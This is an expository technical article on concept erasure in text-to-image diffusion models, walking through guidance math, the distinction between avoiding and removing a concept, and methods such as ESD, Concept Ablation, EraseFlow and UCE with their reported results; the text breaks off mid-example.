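# Concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models: steering away from a concept versus removing it

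## How a diffusion model draws a concept, and two ways to stop it

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, the target concept, and goes on producing everything else much as before. The target can be a painter's style, a kind of object or a particular person's face. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) gives Van Gogh's style, cars and the actor Emma Watson as examples. Most of the research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Experiments usually use Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

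Developers erase concepts because they gather training pictures from the internet in bulk, and these include sexual and violent images, copyrighted work and photographs of real people. They could remove this material from the data and train again, but *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes the cost of that as extremely high. Commercial services commonly filter prompts and finished pictures instead. A filter is separate from the model, so someone who runs the model at home can delete it, and a 2022 tutorial claims to show how in five seconds. An edit to the weights is part of the model file, so it is still there when someone downloads the model.

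Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that people could also use concept erasure to suppress culturally or politically significant concepts. Their paper is mainly about whether an edited model has lost a concept or merely avoids it. That distinction depends on how a diffusion model uses a prompt.

### Training and sampling

Training starts with a picture x₀. (Stable Diffusion compresses the picture first, so x₀ there is a smaller array of numbers, a latent, which a decoder later turns back into an image.) The training program picks a noise level t at random, draws Gaussian noise ε, and mixes the two:

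x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t shrinks from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for instance, the mixture holds half the picture's original amplitude and 0.87 of the noise's, and a person would struggle to see what the picture shows. The network receives x_t, the noise level and the caption c, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, c), where θ stands for the network's weights. The diffusion loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

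L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

The average is over pictures, noise levels and draws of noise. Training adjusts θ to reduce this average, and the model is never trained separately to draw.

It may seem odd that guessing noise should produce an artist. But a network can separate noise from a dog only if its weights encode a good deal about what dogs look like, and the mathematics makes this precise. For a fixed x₀, the noisy image x_t follows a Gaussian distribution centred on √ᾱ_t x₀, and the gradient of its log density works out as −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t). Many different pictures could lie behind the same x_t. Averaging the expression over all of them, each weighted by how probable it is, gives the gradient of the log density of noisy images as a whole. This gradient is the score. An average is also exactly what minimises a squared error, so a well-trained network satisfies

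ε_θ(x_t) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇ log p_t(x_t)

where p_t is the density of noisy images at level t and the gradient is with respect to x_t. The score is an arrow attached to every possible noisy image, and it points in the direction of more probable images. The minus sign means that subtracting the predicted noise moves the image along the arrow.

Sampling follows the arrows. The program starts from pure noise and, at each step, uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean picture:

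x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

It then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise again, at a slightly lower noise level, and repeats. Lu and colleagues take 50 steps in their experiments. This deterministic sampler, called DDIM, adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step.

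A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, which enter the network through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, one matrix converts every text vector into a key and another converts it into a value, while each location in the picture produces a query. The better a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value is added to that location. Because the text has to pass through these two matrices, they are a convenient place to intervene. *Erasing Concepts* (Bui, 2025) divides erasure methods into attention-based ones, which change the matrices, and output-based ones, which retrain the network's predictions. The network's other layers work on the half-formed picture and never receive the text directly, so an edit could in principle disconnect the word "dog" from the picture without changing the layers that complete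 a partly drawn dog.

### Guidance as a hidden classifier

A sampler that used only the prediction for the prompt would follow the prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced, corrects this, and Han (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions*, still calls it a cornerstone of modern text-to-image generation. During training, the program blanks out the caption for some of the pictures. The same network thereby learns to give two predictions: a conditional one, ε(x_t, c), and an unconditional one with the empty prompt, ε(x_t, ∅). At every sampling step the program computes both and combines them:

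ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

The prompt has no influence when w = 0, and the formula reduces to the conditional prediction when w = 1. Users of Stable Diffusion commonly set w to about 7.5, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

Bayes' rule shows what the bracket is. For a noisy image x_t and a prompt c,

p_t(c | x_t) = p_t(x_t | c) p(c) / p_t(x_t)

Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x_t. The term p(c) does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

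∇ log p_t(c | x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)

Both gradients on the right are scores, and the network estimates both. Putting its predictions in their place gives

ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇ log p_t(c | x_t)

An image classifier computes p_t(c | x_t), the probability that the label is "dog" given the noisy image. So the bracket gives the direction to change the image to make a classifier more confident that it shows a dog. This classifier is implicit in the difference between two noise predictions, so no one has to train it. An older technique, classifier guidance, steers the sampler with the gradient of a separate classifier network, which is why the newer one is called classifier-free guidance. Erasure papers such as *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) still explain guidance using Bayes' theorem.

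*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, visualizes the bracketed term for several prompts by multiplying it by ten and passing it through the image decoder. The paper describes the term as the "residual noise that corresponds to the concept", and its method trains the model to steer in the opposite direction.

A guided sampler adds two terms. The unconditional prediction covers everything the model can draw, weighted by how likely the model is to draw it. The bracketed term steers the sampler towards pictures that match the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 pictures drawn from an empty prompt include five dogs and one wolf. The prompt "a dog" pushes the sampler towards the five dogs. If the model had no chance of drawing a dog from an empty prompt, the bracketed term could not produce one, because at w = 1 the probability of a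 picture x given the prompt c is proportional to p(x) p(c | x), which is zero when p(x) is zero.

(For larger w the sampler follows the score of p_t(x_t) p_t(c | x_t)^w at each noise level. The finished pictures then match no simple formula exactly, but the division of labour is the same.)

### The dog and the nonsense string

Researchers usually test an erasure by prompting the model for the erased concept. If a model edited to erase dogs responds to "image of a dog" with a well-formed picture of something else, it is natural to conclude that the erasure worked.

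According to Lu and colleagues, this verdict rests on an analogy. An ordinary diffusion model prompted with a random string such as "asdf hjasfk" produces a coherent picture rather than noise. When an edited model gives the same sort of output for "dog", the word therefore seems to have no meaning in that model, and it is easy to conclude that the concept of a dog has been removed.

The guidance formula explains why a nonsense prompt can still produce a coherent picture. Nothing in training tied "asdf hjasfk" to any kind of picture, so the conditional prediction should stay fairly close to the unconditional one or differ from it arbitrarily. The unconditional prediction then mostly determines the picture and is enough to make it coherent, so a coherent picture is not evidence that the model interpreted the prompt.

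The unedited model can draw dogs, but its output for a gibberish prompt like "asdf hjasfk" doesn't show that. Similarly, if the edited model draws no dog when prompted with "dog", this shows only that the word no longer leads to dogs. Another word, or something other than a word, might still do so. An edit that removed the model's ability to draw dogs would pass this test, but so would one that only made the model treat "dog" as gibberish.

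### Guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal

Lu and colleagues name these two possibilities and describe them in words. They call them conceptual models, meaning idealised accounts of what an edit does to the generator. We can state both more precisely using the split between the unconditional prediction and the bracket.

S_C is the set of pictures that show the target concept C. P(S_C) is the probability that the model draws one of them from an empty prompt, and P(S_C | c) is the probability that it draws one from the concept's own prompt, c.

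Guidance-based avoidance changes which images a prompt selects. It reduces P(S_C | c), the probability of generating the concept given the prompt, to nearly zero, but leaves P(S_C), the probability without a prompt, about the same.

Destruction-based removal lowers P(S_C) itself, ideally to zero, and leaves the guidance for the prompt intact. The guidance still steers sampling towards the region where the concept used to be, but the sampler ends up at the nearest output that is still probable.

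In the dog example, a model trained by avoidance still produces about five dogs in 1,000 pictures from an empty prompt. The prompt "a dog" gives something unrelated, such as a teapot or a beach, and the result may differ each time. But a dog may well appear in a picture of a crowded park, and if the model is given a photograph of a dog with the middle cut out, it can probably fill in the gap. After removal, there are no dogs in the 1,000 pictures or in the park. The prompt "a dog" gives a wolf, or something else close to a dog that the model can still draw, and the gap in the photograph is filled with something that doesn't belong there. Lu and colleagues expect removal to hold up better against attempts to recover the concept, but also to do more harm to neighbouring concepts, so pictures of wolves may get worse too.

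Partly removing a concept barely changes the output for its prompt as long as guidance is intact. In the example, dogs are five times as common as wolves in the unconditional distribution. If the implicit classifier gives a dog picture a probability of 0.9 of having the caption "dog", and a wolf picture 0.01, then at w = 1 the prompt "a dog" favors dogs over wolves by 5 × 0.9 to 1 × 0.01, or 450 to 1. An edit that makes dogs ten times rarer in the unconditional distribution still leaves them ahead by 45 to 1. Wolves become more likely than dogs only if the edit makes dogs more than 450 times rarer. Larger values of w require an even bigger cut, because they raise the classifier's preference to a power. An edit that works by removal alone therefore has to be very thorough before it appears to work.

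Real methods need not match either ideal. The same network makes both the conditional and the unconditional prediction, so an edit aimed at one can easily affect the other. Lu and colleagues concede that the division is not absolute and that future methods may require additional conceptual models.

### From "likelihood" to "unconditional likelihood"

The definition of removal changed slightly over the course of 2025. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues first presented the two models in *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a paper for a workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They wrote that removal methods "suppress the model's associated likelihood with the concept being erased". In the longer preprint of May 2025, they defined removal as "reducing the likelihood of generating the target concept". In the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference,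 they defined it as reducing the "unconditional likelihood" of generating the concept, "potentially removing it entirely".

Without the word "unconditional", the definition would not distinguish removal from avoidance. The likelihood of generating a dog depends on the prompt, and when the prompt is "a dog", avoidance lowers it just as removal does. Any erasure that passes the ordinary test would therefore count as removal. In the preprint's review of earlier work, Lu and colleagues describe Erased Stable Diffusion as fine-tuning the model to minimise the likelihood of generating the concept, which is almost word for word their definition of removal. In their results, they classify the same method as avoidance. Both statements are defensible, because the first concerns likelihood given the prompt and the second concerns what remains when the prompt plays no part.

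The new wording also changes what counts as evidence. If removal is a claim about how likely the model is to produce the concept without guidance, then searching for cleverer prompts is a somewhat indirect test, since prompts act through guidance, which may itself have changed. The abstract of the NeurIPS version lists a new probe that avoids this problem. On Lu and colleagues' account, they train a small classifier on noisy latents to recognise the erased concept, and at each sampling step they use its gradient to push the latent towards that concept. This is classifier guidance, with a real classifier replacing the implicit one, which may no longer work. If the erased concept is "dog" and a dog appears, it depends little on the word "dog" in the prompt. The test is not perfectly clean, because a strong enough push from the classifier could supply some of the dog itself.

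The word "potentially" also makes removal a question of degree. If a model used to draw 50 dogs in 10,000 images and now draws one, some removal has occurred, but the model can still draw dogs. A low likelihood also doesn't mean that the model's knowledge of dogs is gone. The layers that render fur and snouts could survive an edit that makes dogs very improbable, and a little further training might bring the dogs back.

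An edited model may not have a well-defined likelihood. The argument from Bayes' rule treated the network's predictions as scores because training had minimised the diffusion loss, but erasure usually trains the network towards a different objective. According to *Set You Straight* (2025), this fine-tuning leaves a predicted score that no longer accurately gives the direction in which likelihood increases. The edited network still predicts a direction for every noisy image, and the sampler still follows these directions to a finished picture, but they may not be the gradient of any density. P(S_C) is easier to define, because it can mean the fraction of pictures that show a dog when the edited model is run many times with an empty prompt. Estimating that fraction for a concept as rare as five in 1,000 takes a great many pictures, and the result depends somewhat on the sampler.

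## Training the prompt to produce a substitute

The methods below fine-tune the network to output the noise prediction for a substitute concept when the prompt names the target concept. This training acts on the conditional prediction ε(x_t, c), but it can also change the unconditional prediction because both use the same weights.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion, usually shortened to ESD, is the method that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the name of the concept and no pictures. The training program keeps two copies of the model, a frozen one with the original weights θ* and one whose weights θ it changes. At each step it takes random noise and uses the changing copy to denoise it part of the way with the target's prompt c, which gives a half-finished image x_t. It passes x_t to the frozen copy twice, once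 with the prompt c and once with the empty prompt, and combines the two answers:

ε_goal = ε_θ*(x_t, ∅) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)]

Then it adjusts θ to bring ε_θ(x_t, c) closer to ε_goal. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one image per step.

The bracket is the one from classifier-free guidance. The minus sign reverses it, and η sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose training succeeds perfectly and leaves the unconditional prediction as it was. A guided sampler with scale w then computes

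ε̂ = ε_θ*(x_t, ∅) − wη [ε_θ*(x_t, c) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)]

With η = 1 and the usual w of 7.5, typing "dog" into the edited model has the same effect as typing it into the original with a guidance scale of −7.5. Every sampling step moves the image away from dogs. Nobody has specified what it should move towards, so the substitute is whatever the unconditional prediction favours once dogs are out of reach. (The formula also implies a particular density for the edited model, which a later section examines.)

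To reach ε_goal, the network's output for the prompt c has to move from its original prediction by (1 + η) times the bracket, which is twice the bracket at η = 1, four times at η = 3 and eleven times at η = 10. Gandikota and colleagues tested models edited to erase nudity and found that a larger η removed more nudity but also lowered an image classifier's accuracy more on pictures of ordinary objects. At η = 1 the edit removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered accuracy by 7%. The figures were 88% and 14% at η = 3, and 92% and 34% at η = 10.

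### ESD-x and ESD-u

ESD has two main versions, which share an objective but train different layers. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the text enters, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* motivates the split with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention responds to the car only when the word is in the prompt, while self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other, responds in both cases.

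The ESD objective does not constrain the unconditional prediction, so how much that prediction changes depends on which layers are trained. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers. The empty prompt passes through these too, but its text-encoder vectors differ from those for "Van Gogh", and training can change what the matrices do to one set with only a small effect on the other. ESD-x should therefore leave the unconditional prediction nearly intact, which is avoidance. ESD-u trains layers that process the partly denoised image whatever the prompt is. Its edit should also change the unconditional prediction and make the concept somewhat rarer everywhere, even though training uses only the concept's own prompt. This is an unplanned step towards removal.

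The experiments mostly fit this account. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, traces of his style also disappeared from pictures in other painters' styles. ESD-x removed his style only when the prompt named him. *SPEED* (2025) reran both versions on three artistic styles and found them about equally effective at erasing the target style, but ESD-u nearly always changed the other styles more.

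Nudity is a useful case because prompts can produce it without naming it. The I2P benchmark has 4,703 prompts that tend to lead to inappropriate images, and many of them contain no explicit term. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 134 from ESD-u, and 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on filtered data. So ESD-u reduces nudity even when the prompt doesn't contain the word. These results don't show whether it also makes nudity less likely under an empty prompt, because every I2P prompt still influences the image.

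For styles, 13 people saw five real works by an artist plus one more picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the last picture. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16 and unedited Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. Pictures from ESD-x averaged 1.12, far below the similar artist's score, perhaps because the edited model steers away from the style rather than just ignoring the artist's name.

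Objects are harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each to erase one easily recognised class such as "golf ball", and ran an image classifier on 500 pictures per class. The classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%. Its accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure clearly failed for churches, which the classifier still recognised in 54.2% of pictures, against 73.8% before the edit, because the model stopped drawing crosses but kept drawing the buildings. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that churches survived ESD. Of the methods it compared on objects, ESD was the weakest at erasing the target but preserved the remaining objects well.

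ESD remains a standard baseline. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compares against it on flow-matching generators, a newer family of models that predict a velocity (the direction in which a noisy image should move) instead of the noise that diffusion models predict. *FlowErase-OPD* also describes a later method that applies ESD's negative guidance to those velocities.

### Concept Ablation

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) has the user choose the substitute, called the anchor, whereas ESD doesn't specify one. After the edit, the prompt "Grumpy Cat" should produce an ordinary cat, and "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" should produce an ordinary painting of olive trees.

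Write s for the substitute's prompt and c for the target's. The aim is for the edited model, prompted with c, to have the same distribution as the original model prompted with s. The usual measure of mismatch between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, which is zero only when the two are equal. Kumari and colleagues apply it to the whole sampling path, from pure noise x_T to the finished picture x₀:

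D_KL( p_θ*(x₀, …, x_T | s) ‖ p_θ(x₀, …, x_T | c) )

This simplifies because both paths start from the same Gaussian noise and each step depends only on the one before it. The probability of a path is therefore a product with one factor per step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the shared starting factor cancels. This leaves one KL divergence per step, averaged over the noisy images x_t that the original model produces while drawing s.

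Next, each step of a random sampler is a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ_t², and its mean is a linear combination of x_t and the predicted noise:

μ = [x_t − (1 − α_t) ε / √(1 − ᾱ_t)] / √α_t

Here α_t is the ratio of ᾱ_t to its value one noise level lower. Finally, the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_t². Both means contain the same x_t, so it drops out, and the loss for step t is

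k_t ‖ε_θ*(x_t, s) − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

where k_t collects the constants. Matching two distributions over pictures has turned into matching two noise predictions. (A deterministic sampler has σ_t = 0, so the derivation doesn't cover it, but if the predictions agree everywhere then such a sampler also draws the same pictures for both prompts.)

For Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them with the original model. They then made a second caption for each image by replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat". The training program adds noise to an image, computes the network's prediction with each caption and pulls the Grumpy Cat prediction towards the cat one. To save memory, it uses the network being trained for both predictions instead of keeping a frozen copy, and blocks gradients through the cat prediction so that it serves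 only as a target. The model's output for "cat" may still drift, since the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word. To guard against this, the program adds a retention term, which is the ordinary diffusion loss on the cat images with their original captions. An edit takes about five minutes.

They also tried a cruder variant that pairs the caption "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with random cat pictures and trains on the plain diffusion loss. Both variants work, but matching predictions converges faster and does as well or better on related concepts.

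The objective covers only the target's prompts, which explains several results. After an edit that erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the painting. When Kumari and colleagues trained only the text embedding, the vector that represents the words, a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the concept back. Training the cross-attention matrices instead kept the concept erased despite misspellings. In another experiment, they erased "kids with guns", using "kids" as the substitute and adding retention terms for kids and for guns separately. The edited model then drew kids without guns when asked for both, and still drew guns when asked for guns. This edit changes what the combination of words produces and is meant to leave the model able to draw every part of the forbidden picture.

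The choice of training images may also matter. The KL divergence averages over images of the substitute, so the network learns how to respond to "Van Gogh" when its input is a noisy generic painting. Kumari and colleagues also tried averaging over images of the target, which approximates the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. This version did slightly worse on specific characters and slightly better on styles, and it erased famous paintings that the standard version had failed to erase. Perhaps training on noisy Van Goghs changes how the layers handle those pictures, whatever words accompany them.

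Every prompt, including the empty one, begins with the same marker, so its first text vector is always the same. In their code, Kumari and colleagues block gradients through that vector. This should give the unconditional prediction some protection, but the prediction could still shift because the matrices change.

### Changing the guidance and nothing else

Hong, Lee and Woo, in *All but One*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2024, set out to provide that guarantee. Their argument starts from the split between the unconditional prediction and the bracket. If the aim is to change what one prompt means, it should be enough to change the bracket. Any movement of the unconditional prediction adds itself to every picture the model draws. So their loss has a term for each:

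‖γ [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)] − γ [ε_θ*(x_t, s) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)]‖² + λ ‖ε_θ(x_t, ∅) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)‖²

The first term makes the target's guidance equal to the substitute's. The second penalises any change in the unconditional prediction, ε_θ(x_t, ∅). Training could otherwise reduce the first term just by changing the unconditional prediction, so the program blocks gradients through this prediction in the first term. For nudity, Hong and colleagues use γ = 7.5, λ = 5 and 200 training steps.

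This is the clearest deliberate case of guidance-based avoidance, although the paper predates the term. If both parts of the loss reach zero, the concept's prompt produces the substitute, and an empty prompt produces exactly the same pictures as before, including those of the target concept.

Hong and colleagues generated 1,000 random objects with the original and edited models from the same starting noise, and compared each pair with a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Their method scored 0.762, Concept Ablation 0.657 and ESD 0.231. However, their method erased nudity much less thoroughly than ESD did. The nudity detector's score was 0.69 for the unedited model, 0.33 for their method, 0.45 for Concept Ablation and 0.04 for ESD. The edit also worked poorly on painting styles, where it tended either to erase most styles at once or to do too little.

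In their most telling experiment, Hong and colleagues turned the penalty off by setting λ = 0. They took a real nude image, ran the sampler backwards to turn it into noise, and denoised it with the edited model. An unedited model would roughly reproduce the picture, but the edited model removed the nudity, even when they used the empty prompt throughout. Without the penalty, an objective written entirely in terms of guidance had changed the unconditional prediction enough for the model to lose some of the concept. The shared weights alone caused this, which is a reason to doubt that any fine-tuning method is pure avoidance unless something in the objective forces it to be.

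### Other measures of mismatch

Concept Ablation's squared error came from the KL divergence, and Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, ask what happens with a different measure. An f-divergence between densities p and q is

D_f(p ‖ q) = ∫ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) dx

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence. Another member of the family, the squared Hellinger distance, is 1 minus the overlap of the two densities, ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx. A third, the χ² divergence, penalises large mismatches very heavily.

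Between Gaussians of equal variance, each of these depends only on the distance d between the two noise predictions, in suitable units. Leaving out constants, the KL loss is d², the Hellinger loss is −exp(−d²) and the χ² loss is exp(d²). The slope of each loss with respect to d determines how hard a training example pulls on the weights:

| Distance d | KL: 2d | Hellinger: 2d·exp(−d²) | χ²: 2d·exp(d²) |
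|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 218 |

The Hellinger slope never exceeds about 0.86, its value at d ≈ 0.71. Once two densities are far apart, they have almost no overlap left to lose, so moving them further apart changes the Hellinger distance very little, while the KL divergence keeps growing. An example on which the two predictions disagree strongly therefore cannot disrupt training with a very large update. But such an example also teaches the model very little, so training could be slow when the substitute is very different from the target. Novello and colleagues discuss this weakness, which they call saturation, for a related family of losses that need a second network to estimate the divergence. They think it matters less in erasure because the model has already been pretrained.

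All these losses reach their minimum at the same point, where the target's prompt gives the substitute's prediction. The choice of f affects how training reaches that point and what else it changes in the model. In one edit, the generated images broke down partway through training with squared error and then recovered, while with the Hellinger loss they changed smoothly. In an edit that erased Grumpy Cat from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a CLIP model's accuracy at recognising Snoopy fell from 1.00 to 0.70 with the squared-error loss, but only to 0.97 with the Hellinger loss.

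Novello and colleagues write that the Hellinger version consistently dominates squared error, but their results are a little more mixed. In the Grumpy Cat test, CLIP still recognised Grumpy Cat with an accuracy of 0.70 after the Hellinger edit and 0.53 after the squared-error edit, where lower accuracy means better erasure. The Hellinger edit may have done less damage to Snoopy partly because it was weaker. The evidence for the Hellinger loss is stronger on nudity, where it erased more. It cut the rate of nudity on I2P prompts from 0.669 to 0.063, compared with 0.120 for Concept Ablation.

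### Matching whole trajectories

Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *EraseFlow*, that these methods train on single noise levels picked at random. Early sampling steps leave many outcomes open and late ones leave few, so treating them all alike may waste effort. EraseFlow instead trains on the whole trajectory from noise to picture.

It borrows its objective from generative flow networks, models that learn to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to some reward. One condition that guarantees this, trajectory balance, equates the probability of drawing a picture with that of noising it back up again, after rescaling by the reward R and a single learned number Z:

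Z ∏ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = R ∏ q(x_t | x_{t−1})

Each q is a step that adds noise. The reward would normally come from a classifier that scores how well a picture fits the substitute, but many concepts have no reliable classifier. Kusumba and colleagues instead give a constant reward β to every trajectory generated from the substitute's prompt, and zero to all others. In each round, the program generates a picture from a safe prompt such as "fully dressed", then computes how probable the same trajectory would be under the prompt "nudity". The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the equation above.

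Their main theoretical result is a proposition. Assume that the constant-reward loss for the target's prompt is zero and that the original model satisfies trajectory balance for the substitute's prompt. Then, at every step,

p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = p_θ*(x_{t−1} | x_t, s)

and so the finished pictures have the same distribution too. The idea of the proof is that the noising factors are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves two sampling chains that give every trajectory the same probability. Two such chains must agree at each step. The proposition concludes that "the visual concept unique to c is completely erased".

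That conclusion goes further than the equation, which covers only the prompt c, not "naked", prompts for scenes where nudity is merely likely, or the empty prompt. In the notation of the previous section, the equation sets P(S_C | c) to the value that P(S_C | s) had before the edit and leaves P(S_C) free, which is close to a formal statement of what avoidance achieves. A model could satisfy the proposition perfectly and still generate the concept from an empty prompt as often as before.

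The assumption of zero loss is also hard to satisfy. For an ideal diffusion model, Bayes' rule makes the ratio of the two products equal to p(x₀ | s)/p(x_T). This ratio varies between trajectories because some pictures are more probable than others, so a single number Z cannot match it on all of them. As Kusumba and colleagues write the loss, even a model that copied the substitute's distribution perfectly would not have exactly zero loss on every trajectory. The proposition is better read as a description of the training's goal, and support for the method comes from experiments.

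EraseFlow's edit takes 2.8 minutes, compared with 45 for ESD in the same comparison, but it needs 42 gigabytes of memory, while ESD needs 12. An attack that searches for prompts that revive nudity succeeded 34% of the time against EraseFlow and 79% against ESD. For painting styles the rates were close, at 65% and 68%. The proposition does not rule out these attacks, which are discussed in a later section, because they work by finding prompts other than c.

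### Choosing the substitute

The methods above differ in what they substitute for the target concept, and the choice affects both how much the model is damaged and how completely the concept is erased. Novello and colleagues list the options as the empty prompt, a broader category that contains the target, a closely related concept, and a distant one.

If the substitute is the empty prompt, the user doesn't have to choose one. Setting η = 0 in ESD's formula gives this target, and Hong and colleagues tested a published method that uses it, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion. It scored 0.309 on their structural similarity test, not much better than ESD. Both methods also corrupted pictures of unrelated things, especially from short prompts. Hong and colleagues suspect that forcing arbitrary concepts onto the unconditional prediction disrupts what the network has learned about the meanings of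 words. Some harm is to be expected, because the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" has to move by the full difference between it and the empty prompt's prediction, which includes everything about cats. To reach "cat" it only has to lose whatever separates this cat from others, and a smaller change to shared weights should do less damage elsewhere.

A broader category can be a poor substitute because it may include the target. If training succeeds, the target's prompt produces the target as often as the substitute's prompt did before training. For example, if a model draws a dog for 30% of prompts that say "an animal", erasing "dog" with "animal" as the substitute would still leave a dog in 30% of the pictures made from "a dog". The overlap is tiny for Grumpy Cat or Van Gogh, but Kumari and colleagues had this problem when erasing individual training images that the model had memorised. As substitutes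 they used paraphrases of the caption that triggered the copy, and many paraphrases produced the same copy. They moved the worst of these into the set of prompts to erase and filtered the remaining copies out of the training images. After that, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%, averaged over eight images.

A substitute also brings its own associations. Hong and colleagues give the example of replacing "bubble guns" with "guns", which also evokes war and violence. They try to isolate the core of the concept by keeping only the largest differences between the substitute's prediction and the unconditional one.

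How precisely the user has to choose the substitute is less clear. Kumari and colleagues replaced Grumpy Cat with "British Shorthair Cat", a specific breed, and with "Felidae", the whole cat family, and both worked well. According to Novello and colleagues, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses adversarial training to find the best substitute, with a loss made of two squared errors, and finds that the best substitute is close in meaning to the target.

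Novello and colleagues write that the field had still not agreed on a best substitute in 2026, and they designed their framework to accept any of the four kinds. They cite a 2025 study by George and colleagues, which found that using a broad category or a close relative leaves a model more likely to recover the concept if someone later fine-tunes it for another purpose. A distant substitute makes the edit more durable, but a user who asks for a dog gets an unrelated picture. Small changes spare neighbouring concepts, but they may also be the easiest for later training to undo.

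## Rewriting cross-attention weights, once or repeatedly

Concept Ablation and ESD-x change the cross-attention matrices through many small training steps. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) calculate the new matrices in a single step, without images or training. Their method, UCE, needs a list of words to redirect, a substitute for each, and optionally a list of words to leave alone.

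### The least-squares edit

UCE edits the key matrix and the value matrix of each layer in the same way, so one formula covers both. Let W_old be either matrix before the edit, c the target's vector, s the substitute's vector, and p₁, p₂ and so on the vectors of the words to preserve. The new matrix W should turn c into W_old s, which is what the layer used to compute for the substitute, and should treat the preserved words as before. UCE chooses the W that makes the total squared error smallest:

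‖Wc − W_old s‖² + Σ_j ‖Wp_j − W_old p_j‖²

With several targets, the first term also becomes a sum. The expression is quadratic in W, so its minimum is where the gradient is zero:

(Wc − W_old s) cᵀ + Σ_j (W − W_old) p_j p_jᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W gives the closed-form solution:

W = W_old (s cᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ) (c cᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space of text vectors, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Later implementations add a penalty λ‖W − W_old‖² on any change to the matrix, which adds λ times the identity matrix to both brackets. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term guarantees the inverse exists. TIME, an older editing method, had the penalty but no list of preserved words, so it protected every direction equally. For example, Gandikota and colleagues say that an edit to make the model draw more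 female doctors might also change how it draws teachers.

To erase an artist, UCE uses a word like "art" as the substitute, and for nudity it uses the empty prompt. On the ten object classes from the ESD experiments, a classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of UCE's pictures, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8%, slightly higher than for the unedited model, although the preservation list was empty. On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

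Gandikota and colleagues also tested how many artists one edit can erase. With up to 100 erased, the pictures matched their prompts nearly as well as before. Their CLIP score, a separate model's rating of the match, was 30.08, against 31.32 for the original. At 500 artists the score fell to 21.06 and image quality collapsed. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, because it can be applied to any generator whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

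### An example in two dimensions

Suppose text vectors have two numbers and the old matrix is the identity, so the layer outputs each word's own vector. The target is (1, 0), the substitute is (0, 1), and the only preserved word is (0.6, 0.8). There is no penalty term.

Two conditions on independent vectors determine a 2 × 2 matrix, so W can satisfy both exactly. Since W must turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), its first column is (0, 1). The second column (a, b) has to satisfy

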